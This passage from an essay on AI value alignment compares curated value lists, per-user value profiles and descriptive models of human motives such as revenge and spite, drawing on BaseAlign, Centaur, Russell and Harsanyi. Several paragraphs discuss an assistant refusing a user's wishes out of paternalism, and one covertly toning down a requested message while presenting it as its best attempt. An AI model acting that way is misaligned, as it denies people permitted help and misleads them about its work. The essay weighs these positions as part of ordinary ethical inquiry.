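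The method used to derive the target also explains why its numbers are so extreme. For each value, it finds the number *x* that minimizes the sum of |*x* − *w*| − |*x* − *l*| over all the pairs, where *w* is the preferred reply's score and *l* is the rejected reply's. This puts the target close to the replies people preferred and far from the ones they rejected.

The result shows which way people leaned but not how strongly. Suppose no reply opposes pleasure, and the preferred replies average 0.31 on hedonism while the rejected ones average 0.30. A target of 1 then gives 0.69 − 0.70, or −0.01 per pair, while a target of 0 gives 0.31 − 0.30, or +0.01. The target of 1 is chosen even though the two averages differ by only 0.01. So the 1 for hedonism in the table doesn't necessarily mean that people wanted an assistant devoted to pleasure, nor does the 0 for achievement necessarily mean that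 they were firmly against ambition.

### Lists in prose

Companies that deploy language models write their lists of values in sentences. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, each setting out how the company wants its models to behave. In 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a way of training models on written principles. A model judges which of two replies better fits a principle, and its verdicts replace some of the human judgements in further training. The principle plays the same role as the ten numbers in BaseAlign.

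A written principle can attach conditions to a value. The caterer has a fair claim to her money, but she also wants to humiliate the man who owes it. A principle can direct a model to help her recover the money but not to help her humiliate him, with an exception if, say, the client needs to know about a fraud. BaseAlign instead pushes every reply towards the same ten scores, regardless of who is asking or why.

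But prose also leaves more to interpretation. "Don't help users harm other people" doesn't settle whether a true but damaging account of the partner's conduct counts as harm when the reader is a client who might want to know. The model's answer depends on everything else in its training, including text by people who think such a partner deserves what he gets. People who write such a list therefore control less of the outcome than its wording suggests.

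BaseAlign has a similar problem, because its evaluator has to interpret each reply. Ye and colleagues report that the evaluator matches psychologists' judgements about 90 per cent of the time. When it misjudges a reply, the model is trained on the wrong score.

### What a list has in its favour

The most direct argument for a list is that if nothing in the system's objective rewards the partner's humiliation, the system has no reason to seek it for its own sake. It might still humiliate him as a means to something else, as the system that sent the harsh letter to collect the debt could have done. But it would have no reason to continue once he had paid, or to look for other chances to humiliate him.

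This matters more for an AI than for a person because the same system may serve both sides of a quarrel. The former partner may be asking the same assistant for help against the caterer. An assistant that adopted each user's desire for revenge would escalate the feud, while one whose objective excluded those desires could help them both work towards a settlement.

This argument assumes that the values a system expresses affect what it does. Ye and colleagues offer some support for that. They used the replies of 33 language models to build a rival to Schwartz's list of ten values. Their five values are social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Using models' scores on these five, a simple classifier predicted which of two models would do better on a safety test about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent using Schwartz's values and 50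 per cent by guessing. These correlations don't show that changing a model's values would make it safer, but they do make it less likely that the values it expresses are unrelated to its behaviour.

A list also gives critics something specific to dispute. Anyone who reads the table of BaseAlign targets can object that conformity is at 1 while self-direction is at 0. A system trained directly on thousands of human judgements has no such entry to object to. An explicit list is useful even to developers who prefer to learn from data. The preference data already leaned towards hedonism, but this was hard to argue about until Ye and colleagues quantified it.

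Finally, people can agree on a list without agreeing about human nature. A cynic who thinks everyone seeks rank and an optimist who thinks children learn rivalry at school can both accept that an assistant shouldn't help to ruin a colleague. The philosopher John Rawls called agreement of this kind an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. People can write a list without settling questions that psychologists still dispute, such as how much costly punishment comes from envy and how much from a wish to get even, but anyone who builds a descriptive model has to take a view on them.

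Such agreement is easiest when the words are vague. People who all endorse "fairness" may disagree about whether it includes retribution, and they will probably discover this only when someone has to write a rule for a particular case. Still, it is better for people to argue about this over a published draft than to let the system decide.

### Whose self-image the list records

Critics of curation reply that an idealized list describes how its writers would like to be seen. The hand-set BaseAlign target gives this suspicion some support. It rewards achievement, a respectable form of ambition, as highly as possible but does not reward its neighbour on the circle. Academics may find this distinction natural because their careers depend on achievement. The other target, which was produced from people's preferences, does not separate the two values in this way.

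Learning the target from preferences changes whose judgement counts but does not remove the problem. People who compare two replies are deciding which one they approve of, and earlier sections showed how far approval can differ from conduct. Eight of the ten numbers in the two targets agree to within 0.1, and Ye and colleagues treat this close match as evidence that their method works. But we would see the same match if researchers and raters shared an idea of how a well-behaved assistant talks, whether or not that idea was a good one.

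Whether people seem to want an ambitious assistant also depends on the vocabulary researchers use to measure ambition. When Ye and colleagues used human preferences to derive a target for their own five values, the target for self-competence, which includes achievement, recognition and excellence, was 1. When they used Schwartz's values, the target for achievement was 0. Self-competence was also one of the two values associated with lower safety scores, which suggests that raters may reward something the researchers would want to keep in check.

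Both BaseAlign targets set self-direction to 0 and conformity to 1, although people around the world rank self-direction among their most important values. These settings make more sense if they describe how the AI itself should behave, since many people would prefer an AI that isn't very independent. They are worrying as a guide to the advice it gives, because a good adviser cares whether people run their own lives. An evaluator that scores only the text of a reply cannot easily separate the AI's own behavior from its advice. The same ambiguity affects power, since someone can firmly oppose an AI that seeks power for itself and still want it to help them get a promotion.

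Some language models already in use have different value priorities from the BaseAlign targets. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models from the Qwen and Llama families in ten-turn conversations, with another language model playing the user. Without steering, all three favoured universalism over power, though for two of them the preference was small compared with the variation between scenarios. All three also favoured self-direction over security, which is the reverse of both targets.

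In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and compared the answers, on Schwartz's ten values, with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models differed more from the country they most resembled than any two countries differed from each other. Zhang and colleagues say the models cluster around an "idealized value core" and blame current alignment practice.

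Zhang and colleagues' human respondents show more interest in power than an idealized list would allow for. The study sorts them into five types, and the three with elevated power scores cover almost 39 per cent of the sample. But many of the commercial models are closest to one of those three types, which is also high in stimulation and self-direction. So the models' values may be unusual without being especially modest. Zhang and colleagues also found that about half of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. This is a weaker criticism, because nobody expects one assistant's answers to vary as much as those of a country's population.

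An advocate of curation could mostly agree that the list is unrepresentative but deny that this is a fault. An assistant doesn't need to represent people who enjoy dominating others in proportion to their numbers, just as most of us would not want a judge to reproduce the prejudices of the district in proportion. This seems to me a good defense of an unrepresentative list, but it doesn't explain why these particular people should write it.

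Public input could give developers a better justification for what their lists leave out. BaseAlign already lets them take the target values from survey data instead of choosing the values themselves. Because people rank power low and benevolence high, a survey-based target would probably still leave out status-seeking, but developers could then cite the public's ranking as the reason. The target would probably also restore self-direction.

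But a survey of what people value in their own lives doesn't measure what they think an AI should promote. A very ambitious woman might want her assistant to have no ambition. Aligning an AI to average values also gives no protection to people whose values differ from the average. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that BaseAlign assumes a single, consistent target for everyone.

### A separate list for each user

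Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, drop that assumption. They point out that Schwartz's values are neither good nor bad in themselves, and they fit the assistant's advice to each user's priorities. Their profiles come from a representative sample of 959 Americans, who answered 57 questions about how closely a described person resembled them. The answers give each user a score, relative to that user's own average, on each of 19 values, which are a finer division of Schwartz's ten.

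For each request, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the user's score for that value and tells the assistant to follow the two values with the highest products. It can also tell the assistant to give little weight to relevant values for which the user's score is negative.

Suppose that, for the man who wants to outrank his colleague, power and achievement each have a relevance of 1 and benevolence has a relevance of 0.5. If his scores are 1.2, 0.7 and −0.4, the products are 1.2, 0.7 and −0.2. The assistant is then told to favour power and achievement and to play down benevolence. BaseAlign would have trained it away from the advice about undermining his colleague, but these instructions come close to inviting that advice. They would also misrepresent some users, because a negative score means only that someone cares about a value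 less than about most others. A man who rates kindness highly and nearly everything else slightly higher would trigger the same instruction to play down benevolence.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method on 152 of the profiles, using 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. Choosing the relevant values matched users' priorities better than giving the model a full profile or a demographic description. Self-enhancement values, the part of the circle that contains power and achievement, were the hardest to steer towards.

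Liscio and colleagues staged conversations that suggest one possible reason. When they steered the assistant towards one value and had the simulated user push for the opposite one, the side that matched the model's original lean usually prevailed. A model that already leans away from power may therefore resist a personal profile that favours it. That might reassure advocates of curation, but the protection is limited. When the simulated user pushed for power and nobody steered the assistant the other way, the assistant shifted enough to reverse its preference for universalism. They measured this shift from the models' internal activity, so the change in the actual advice may have been larger or smaller.

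Personal profiles thus bring back status-seeking for users who admit to it, but not revenge or spite, because Schwartz's values include neither. The caterer could answer all 57 questions truthfully, and her profile would still not show the assistant that she wants to see her partner humiliated.

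## The case for modelling people as they are

A value survey misses the caterer's wish for revenge. Advocates of a descriptive model would have her assistant learn it from what she does. They claim that a system must model motives like hers to work well among people, and that once it has learned what she wants, it should help her get it. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first is mostly empirical and the second is mostly moral, so someone can accept the first and still reject the second.

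### How systems fail when they expect ideal people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a kitchen game based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks earn points by filling pots with onions and delivering the soup. They trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with other agents. These agents scored very well with partners like those they had trained with, but their scores fell sharply when they were paired with a model of human play. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, the agents used only the top one while human players used both, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while the human filled the bottom one.

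Agents trained in this way had beaten experts at games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues give a small example of how cooperation differs. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for the best possible reply counts on 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent tries a joint plan worth 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the human doesn't play the expected part. So expecting too much of people does the most harm when a system is trying to help them.

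Carroll and colleagues then fitted a simple model to recordings of people playing together and trained a new agent to work with that model. Sixty people recruited online each played with one of three kinds of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. But the partner model has to be reasonably accurate. In simulations, a planning agent that relied on a slightly wrong model got stuck in loops.

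Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation. The human model behaved somewhat randomly, and practice with any erratic partner might make an agent more adaptable, whether or not the partner resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it some support. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that its method, which uses a varied population of artificial partners, coordinated with people better than five rival methods in a study with 73 participants. The five didn't include Carroll and colleagues' agent, so the study doesn't show whether human data would have helped more.

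These failures also concern people's habits more than their motives. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) comes closer to motives with its example of a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though this takes extra moves and earns no extra points. An agent trained to expect partners who maximise points spoils the soup. A taste for tomatoes is very different from a grudge, but the agent makes the same mistake as the assistant that treats the caterer's message as an attempt to collect a debt.

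### Predicting selfish and competitive drivers

A driver who closes a gap to keep another car out is closer to the motives at issue here. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, predicted such behaviour with a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward as an angle, φ:

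value = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

Suppose a driver who closes the gap loses 1 unit of reward, because she has to accelerate and then brake, and the merging driver loses 4. These numbers are invented, but the angles come from Schwarting and colleagues.

| Type of driver | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Value of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | −4 |
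| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | −3.5 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | 2.1 |

The bottom row uses the earlier formula for spite, *x* + *wy*, with *w* set to −1. Only the competitive driver closes the gap. A self-driving car that assumed other drivers were merely selfish would expect the gap to stay open, and might steer into it.

Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges recorded on a Californian highway. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as egoists who react to one another cut the error by about 5 per cent. Fitting a fixed angle to each interaction cut it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle as the cars moved cut it by 25 per cent. Some of that gain comes from modelling drivers as reacting to each other. Compared with the egoist model, the updated angle cut the error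 by about 20 per cent.

This is good evidence that a system predicts people better when it allows for more than self-interest, but weaker evidence about their motives. In one merge, a driver's estimated angle went from egoistic to prosocial and back within seconds, so it seems to describe his driving more than his character. Merging drivers were also estimated to be more competitive than the others, but a driver whose lane is about to end has to push in, however she feels about the car behind. The measure has still proved useful. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists later studies that apply it to roundabouts, junctions without signals and encounters with pedestrians.

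Both of these studies are several years old, and neither used a language model. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found a similar pattern in language models that play a prosecutor, using evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. An ideal reasoner revises a belief as far as the evidence warrants, but real people often revise theirs less. For example, a juror who starts 50 per cent sure of guilt might stop at 70 when the evidence warrants 90. Small models trained against a mixture of such reasoners shifted their target's beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models trained only against ideal ones.

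The targets were other language models, so the gain with human jurors is unknown. The prosecutor in this game tries to get a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Knowing how people think improved the system's performance without making its task a good one.

### Centaur and the dispute over what it knows

Each of these models covers one activity. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many with a single model, Centaur. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices.

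Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choices these people actually made, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on some tasks that were not in its training data. In a game with three slot machines, its figure was about 66 per cent, while the specialised model's was 38 per cent, little better than guessing.

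For advocates of a descriptive model, Centaur is imperfect evidence that a system can learn what motivates people from what they do, because its training data mostly concern learning and individual decisions. Binz and colleagues say they still intend to add data from social psychology and economic games, where revenge and spite would appear. They did test Centaur on economic games outside its training data and report good results.

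Critics dispute what the predictions show. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) separates predicting a person's next choice, given everything that person has done so far, from simulating a series of choices. It finds that Centaur predicts well but the behaviour it generates by itself diverges systematically from human data. Binz and colleagues had run such simulations in three tasks and found a good match, so how closely the simulations match human behaviour may depend on the task. For the caterer, the difference is between guessing how she will react to the next draft and forecasting how the feud will develop over six months.

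Other critics object that Centaur has no theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of the tasks, without training them on it. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that matching human behaviour is not evidence that a model works as a human mind does, just as we learn little about how birds fly from an aeroplane's flight.

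Someone who wants only good predictions can accept most of this criticism. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* allows that an opaque simulator can be valuable if its behaviour is realistic. The criticism is a stronger objection to the claim that a system should serve people's motives, because the system would have to identify a motive before it could serve it. A system like Centaur might predict that the caterer will reject the fourth draft without representing whether she wants to hurt her partner, warn the client or go to bed.

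### Starting from mammals instead of a list

de Font-Reaulx shows what a system needs to know about such a motive. He writes the value of an outcome to someone as the value it has in itself plus the difference it makes to everything else she cares about. Suppose the caterer thinks that humiliating her partner would cut the chance of his poaching another client from 50 to 20 per cent, and that losing one is worth −10 to her. The humiliation is then worth 3 to her as a deterrent. If it is also worth 2 for its own sake, the total is 5. A contract that ruled out further poaching would reduce it to 2. A system that had recorded only the total would go on helping her humiliate him as though nothing had changed.

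Nobody can tell from a single choice what a person wants for its own sake, so a system needs some starting assumptions. An idealized list is one source, and Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose neuroscience as another. They use seven motivational and emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven identify in all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each has its own circuits in the older parts of the brain, although researchers have located those for play less precisely.

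Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. An AI would start with a rough and uncertain version of the mammalian part, add its own reasoning, and refine the result by watching people. A better starting point would let it learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes along the way. In one of their examples, a household robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves it, so it might cook the pet. A robot that began by expecting people to care for their companions would be less likely to do this.

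The proposal keeps much that a curated list removes. It includes rage from the beginning, and Sarma and Hay note that rage can bring feelings of triumph when it leads to victory. But the proposal does not include the four motives ready-made. Rage is directed at a threat, whereas revenge also requires a memory of the injury and a belief that it was unjust. Animals take turns at being dominant in play, but neither status nor spite has a system of its own. An AI would have to learn these motives as products of simpler emotions, human thought and culture.

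This may be an advantage, because it encourages the system to look for the purpose behind a demand. Sarma and Hay describe two friends who can't agree on Indian or Italian food. One wants spice and the other wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits them both. Perhaps the caterer really wants to be taken seriously by a man who treated her as disposable, in which case a full apology in front of the client might satisfy her. But if she wants him to suffer and will accept nothing else, no outcome will satisfy them both.

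The proposal also does not clearly separate a model of people from the AI's objective. Sarma and Hay describe the mammalian values as the starting point for the AI's own goals, which it then refines, so rage could be one of those goals as well as something the AI expects of people.

### The argument from respect

The moral case for serving these motives starts from the premise that people's choices show what matters to them, often more truthfully than their survey answers do. People are also entitled to run their lives by their own priorities, including those their neighbours find petty. An assistant that works for someone but quietly ignores some of her wants substitutes its developer's judgement for hers. Doing so for her own good is paternalism, and developers have no obvious claim to know her good better than she does. The previous section gave some reason to doubt that they do, since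 a curated list can record how its writers like to see themselves.

A defender of curation may reply that refusing to help is different from interfering, since the caterer can still write the email herself. This is a fair point while assistants are optional, but it becomes weaker if most people come to write most of their letters with systems from a few companies that all refuse the same things. An assistant that openly declines to write a cruel message also leaves the decision with her, but it deceives her if it instead tones the message down and presents the result as its best attempt.

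The premise about choices is less secure. A choice shows what motivated someone at the time, but that can be a desire they wish they didn't have. A man who checks his rival's salary every night may wish he could stop. If the assistant treats each check as evidence of what he values, it will give the habit more weight than his own view of it. People often make the same complaint about feeds that learn from clicks. The argument from respect applies best to people who know what motivates them and endorse it.

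### What the motives do for people

These motives are also arguably useful, whether or not anyone approves of them. In the public-goods game described earlier, a man who keeps his 20 units ends up with 44 instead of 32. If the other three players each take more than 4 units from him, keeping the money no longer pays. But punishing him costs them money, and players who care only about money won't do it once the game is nearly over. A free rider who knows this has no reason to fear them. People who want revenge are a more believable threat, because they will pay to punish him even when they gain nothing by it.

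Rivalry can motivate people to do work that a salary alone would not. Favouritism sustains families, and an assistant that insisted on strict impartiality would be no use to a mother planning her daughter's birthday. Spite is harder to defend this way. Someone known to prefer wrecking a deal to seeing the other side come out ahead may get better offers, but only that person benefits.

Critics can reply that an assistant could serve the useful purpose of retaliation directly. To stop partners from taking clients, for instance, it could help the caterer enforce a contract. Advocates of the descriptive view can answer that retaliation deters people because avengers don't calculate whether it is worthwhile, so we can't keep only the worthwhile instances. But a court can also make a threat believable, without anyone having to enjoy carrying it out. Where courts are unreliable, people need private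 retaliation more, though it may not do them much good. In the comparison of 16 cities, players punished generous contributors more heavily where the rule of law was weak.

An assistant would also change the conditions under which these motives have been useful. Revenge takes time, nerve and an opportunity. A system that can find someone's weak point and draft the message in ten seconds removes most of these limits for both sides. A level of vengefulness that keeps people honest when revenge is difficult may cause endless feuds when it is easy. Similarly, if two rival colleagues each have an assistant working on their rank, both may work longer hours for the same single promotion. Their employer may benefit, but it isn't clear that they do.

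### When someone else pays

The argument from respect is strongest where a choice affects only the person who makes it. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic case against paternalism, allows society to restrain people to prevent harm to others. Revenge and spite are by definition aimed at another person. If an assistant refuses, for her partner's sake, to help the caterer ruin him, it isn't being paternalistic, and she can't complain that it claims to know her own good better than she does.

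An assistant should probably help with some things that leave someone else worse off. A man who wins a promotion by doing better work disappoints his rival, but we don't think he has wronged him. People also have a right to some kinds of revenge. The caterer may refuse to work with her partner again and write a mutual friend a letter truthfully explaining why. Most of us would let a secretary type that letter without asking about her motives.

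But "serving" a motive can mean either doing what a person asks or adopting her aim, and the argument from respect supports only the first. If the caterer asks for a truthful letter to the client, an assistant can write a good one. An assistant whose objective counted the partner's humiliation as a good would also pick the most hurtful truths and suggest other people to send the letter to. It might do all this without lying or breaking the law, and a more capable system could do more harm within those limits.

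In-group favouritism is an example of the same thing on a larger scale. A manager is free to give his spare ticket to a man from his home town. But if an assistant that sorts job applications for him learns from his past choices that he likes people from there, it will apply that preference to every applicant, including thousands he would never have read. His right to run his own life doesn't extend to having all those applications sorted by his preference.

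Schwarting and colleagues estimate how competitive other drivers are, but suggest giving a cooperative car a prosocial setting of its own. They don't keep that setting strictly separate from how other people drive, because they also consider letting it become more competitive while the car merges. A car built simply to serve its owner's motives would instead use the owner's setting. For the competitive driver in the table, it would give up 1 unit of his comfort to reduce a stranger's by 4.

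The remaining case for adopting the motive itself is narrower. It applies where the people who stand to lose have agreed to take part or have no claim to equal treatment. An assistant can adopt a chess player's aim of being the best in her club, because her opponents entered the same tournament. It can put a father's children first when it plans his weekend, but not when it marks their exams alongside those of their classmates.

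### When the person regrets it

Suppose the caterer's message would harm only her, perhaps because her partner and the client would just laugh at it. She sends it and regrets it a month later. An advocate of the descriptive view seems to have to choose between her wish to send it and her later regret, and her behaviour at the time is evidence only of the wish.

She may regret sending it because it didn't bring her the peace she expected, just as people in the punishment experiments wrongly expected to feel better. Her assistant could have warned her of this without judging her motive. Or she may have known what would happen and later changed her mind about what kind of person she wants to be. In that case it is less obvious that her later judgment is right. People also come to regret acts of courage and generosity, and an assistant that refused every request someone might later regret would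 refuse many that were worth carrying out.

An assistant also cannot simply assume that people will regret revenge, because they often enjoy it, at least while they are taking it. A developer who blocked the message "because you'll be sorry" would often be wrong, and would be claiming a kind of authority over her that, according to the argument from respect, developers do not have.

The anti-paternalist argument still holds here, but it does not require the assistant to act as soon as she asks. It can tell her what it expects to happen and offer to hold the message until morning. She might also have told it, on a calmer day, to make her wait whenever she writes to him, in which case the delay is her own choice. If she still wants to send the message in the morning, the assistant should send it.

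## The case for predicting with these motives but giving them no weight

The caterer's message is easy to handle when it can harm only her, but in the original case it also ruins her former partner. In that case, a third camp would keep revenge in the assistant's model of humans, where it helps predict what both people will do, but remove it from the assistant's objective.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell states this position briefly on a lecture slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*. He lists ways in which real people make it harder to learn what they want. One is that people are nasty, and his remedy is to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, is more cautious. He proposes giving pride and envy "little or no weight" and then gives several reasons for hesitating. He is confident, however, that a well-designed machine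 could learn the preferences of sadistic demons without behaving like them. Whether today's systems can learn such preferences without acting on them is a separate, empirical question.

### Care, envy and pride in one formula

Russell imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each have some intrinsic well-being from things like shelter, warmth and safety, which are worth having whatever anyone else has. Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus Bob's multiplied by a "caring factor". If the factor is positive, she will give up something to help him. If it is zero, she is selfish and will leave him to starve if she gains by it. If it is negative, her utility rises when his well-being falls, even if her own well-being stays the same. Russell calls this *negative altruism*, which is the same as spite in the earlier formula, *x* + *wy*.

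He thinks negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy and pride. Envy makes Alice unhappy in proportion to Bob's lead over her, and pride pleases her in proportion to her lead over him. Let *a* be Alice's welfare and *b* Bob's, and let *C*, *E* and *P* be the strength of her care, envy and pride. Her utility is then:

*a* + *C*·*b* − *E*(*b* − *a*) + *P*(*a* − *b*)

Collecting the terms gives:

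(1 + *E* + *P*)·*a* + (*C* − *E* − *P*)·*b*

The second version shows why Russell says pride and envy work roughly the same way as sadism. Both are subtracted from the weight on Bob's welfare. If *C* is 0.2, *E* is 0.4 and *P* is 0.3, that weight is −0.5, so Alice gains whenever Bob loses, even though she cares about him a little.

Russell's machine tries to help both Alice and Bob by maximising the sum of their utilities. Suppose Bob cares only about himself. With the numbers above, Alice's welfare has a weight of 1.7 in the sum, and Bob's has a weight of 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A unit of help is then worth more than three times as much if it goes to Alice, only because she is envious and proud. If the designers set *E* and *P* to zero, Alice's welfare has a weight of 1 and Bob's has a weight of 1.2.

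If Bob were exactly as envious and proud as Alice, his terms would cancel hers in the sum, and setting them to zero would change nothing. So the proposal matters most when some people care about rank more than others do. Leaving the terms in would reward whoever cares most, which is hard to defend because rank is zero-sum. As Russell points out, Alice can't improve her position relative to Bob without worsening his.

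The formula covers the four motives unevenly. Spite is a negative *C*, and status-seeking is mostly *P* and *E*. Revenge also appears as a negative *C*, because the formula has no term for what Bob did to Alice in the past, so it can't distinguish an avenger from a sadist. The formula mostly misses in-group favouritism. A manager whose caring factor is 0.5 for people from his home town and zero for everyone else has no negative altruism, so Russell's proposal would let his preferences raise the weight on a townsman's welfare from 1 to 1.5 while a stranger's stays at 1.

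### Expecting a refusal

A bargaining game illustrates the case for using these motives in prediction. Suppose an assistant acts for a client who has to split ten units with a stranger. The client makes one offer, and if the stranger refuses it, neither gets anything. The stranger is spiteful and puts a weight of −0.5 on the client's share, so an offer of *x* is worth *x* − 0.5(10 − *x*) to him. Refusing is worth zero, so he turns down anything below 3.33.

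| Offer | Value to the stranger | His answer | Client's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 | Refuses | 0 |
| 3 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | Refuses | 0 |
| 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Accepts | 6 |
| 5 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | Accepts | 5 |

An assistant that assumes nobody is spiteful will offer 1, since a person who cares only about his own share would rather have 1 than nothing. The other side refuses, and both get nothing. If it expects spite instead, the assistant will offer 4, and its client gets 6.

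The assistant doesn't have to be sure that this stranger is spiteful. Suppose it knows only that some strangers are spiteful and that the rest will accept any offer. An offer of 1 earns 9 from the people who accept it, while an offer of 4 earns 6 from everyone. The higher offer is better on average if more than a third of strangers are spiteful.

However, the stranger gets 4 instead of 1 because of a motive that the assistant is supposed to ignore when it ranks outcomes. Leaving spite out of the objective stops it from affecting the ranking directly, but a spiteful person can still threaten to wreck the deal, and an assistant that predicts well will offer him more to prevent that. If people learned that assistants make better offers to those known to refuse bad ones, some would have a reason to become spiteful, or at least to appear so.

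### Settling or suing

Giving these motives no weight applies to what the assistant recommends. Suppose the caterer can either settle with her partner or sue him. A settlement leaves her with 5 and him with 8. A lawsuit costs her a little and him a great deal.

| Option | Her welfare | His welfare | Her utility with spite at −0.5 | Her utility without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 5 | 8 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 |
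| Sue | 4.9 | 1 | 4.9 − 0.5 = 4.4 | 4.9 |

She much prefers to sue if the spite term is included, but prefers to settle by 0.1 units if it is left out. An assistant that works for her alone and adopts her preferences as they are will recommend the lawsuit, which reduces his welfare by seven units and hers by 0.1. An assistant that follows Russell's proposal will recommend the settlement, but it will expect her to dislike that recommendation because its model of her still includes her spite.

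A system serving both the caterer and the partner would protect him in this case without a special rule, because his loss from a lawsuit is larger than her gain. With spite included, their utilities add up to 9 for the settlement and 5.4 for the lawsuit. But suppose two other people are in exactly the caterer's position and hate him as much as she does. Each of the three gains 3.4 from a lawsuit, for a total of 10.2, and he loses only 7, so the sum favours suing. If the spite term is zero, the settlement has the higher total however many enemies he has.

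Utilitarians, who judge an outcome by adding up everyone's satisfaction, faced this problem long before the designers of machines did. In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2010) points out that someone who looks only at total utility can't distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism. Laundering preferences means removing the objectionable ones before adding up the rest.

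### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

Russell takes his justification from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi says that judging a situation morally means looking at it as an impartial but sympathetic observer would, and he judges right and wrong by the average utility of everyone in society. But he excludes satisfactions that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

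His argument is roughly that an observer of this kind cares whether X gets what he wants because she wishes X well. Her goodwill gives her a reason to help X, but no amount of it could oblige her to help him hurt Y, whom she also wishes well. She can therefore leave out X's wish to hurt Y when she adds up what everyone wants. She still counts his other wishes, such as those for food or company, as much as anybody's.

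The argument is weakest where it moves from "I needn't help" to "it counts for nothing". Perhaps the only reason I needn't help X hurt Y is that Y would lose more than X would gain. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which X's malicious pleasure doesn't harm Y. Suppose a man takes pleasure in a false rumour that his rival has gone bankrupt, and the rumour does the rival no harm. Someone who wished the man well might see a little good in his pleasure, even if she thought less of him for it. So the argument gives an assistant good reason to refuse to hurt people for a user, but weaker reason to treat malicious pleasure as worthless.

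It also covers envy less well than sadism. If Alice envies Bob, a planner can please her by not giving Bob a pay rise, and that doesn't clearly hurt him.

The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, offers a way to reach similar conduct without excluding any desires. His version of utilitarianism gives equal weight to everyone's prudent desires. But he says people shouldn't try to calculate the total each time they act, because they are likely to get it wrong. They should mostly follow general principles that careful utilitarian thinking has selected for working well in ordinary cases. "Don't help people take out their spite on others" could easily be one of them. A designer who accepts Hare's approach can therefore give spite no weight in an assistant while admitting that a spiteful person's satisfaction is worth something. However, the designer would have to drop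 the rule if helping spiteful people turned out to do more good than harm.

### Must kindness go as well?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that anyone who follows this line of thought consistently has to exclude all pure concern for other people, whether kind or malicious. He imagines a man who cares only about himself and a woman who values the man's welfare half as much as her own.

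| Outcome | His welfare | Her welfare | Total welfare | His utility | Her utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 10 |
| *y* | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 11 |

A planner who adds up utilities chooses *y*, and one who adds up welfare chooses *x*. Ng thinks *x* is clearly right. Adding up utilities counts the man's welfare one and a half times, once for him and half again because she cares about him. Her welfare counts only once, so the first planner in effect penalises her for being kind.

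Russell's machine also adds up utilities, and he discusses a similar pair, a selfish Alice and a nice Bob. He concedes that readers may find it grossly unfair if Bob ends up with less because he is nicer. He answers that Bob would be at peace with the outcome, since he cares about Alice. But the woman in Ng's example would not be at peace with *y*, because she herself prefers *x*, by 8 to 5. She would give up half a unit of her own welfare to give the man one, whereas maximizing the sum of utilities could take up to one and a half units from her for the same gain.

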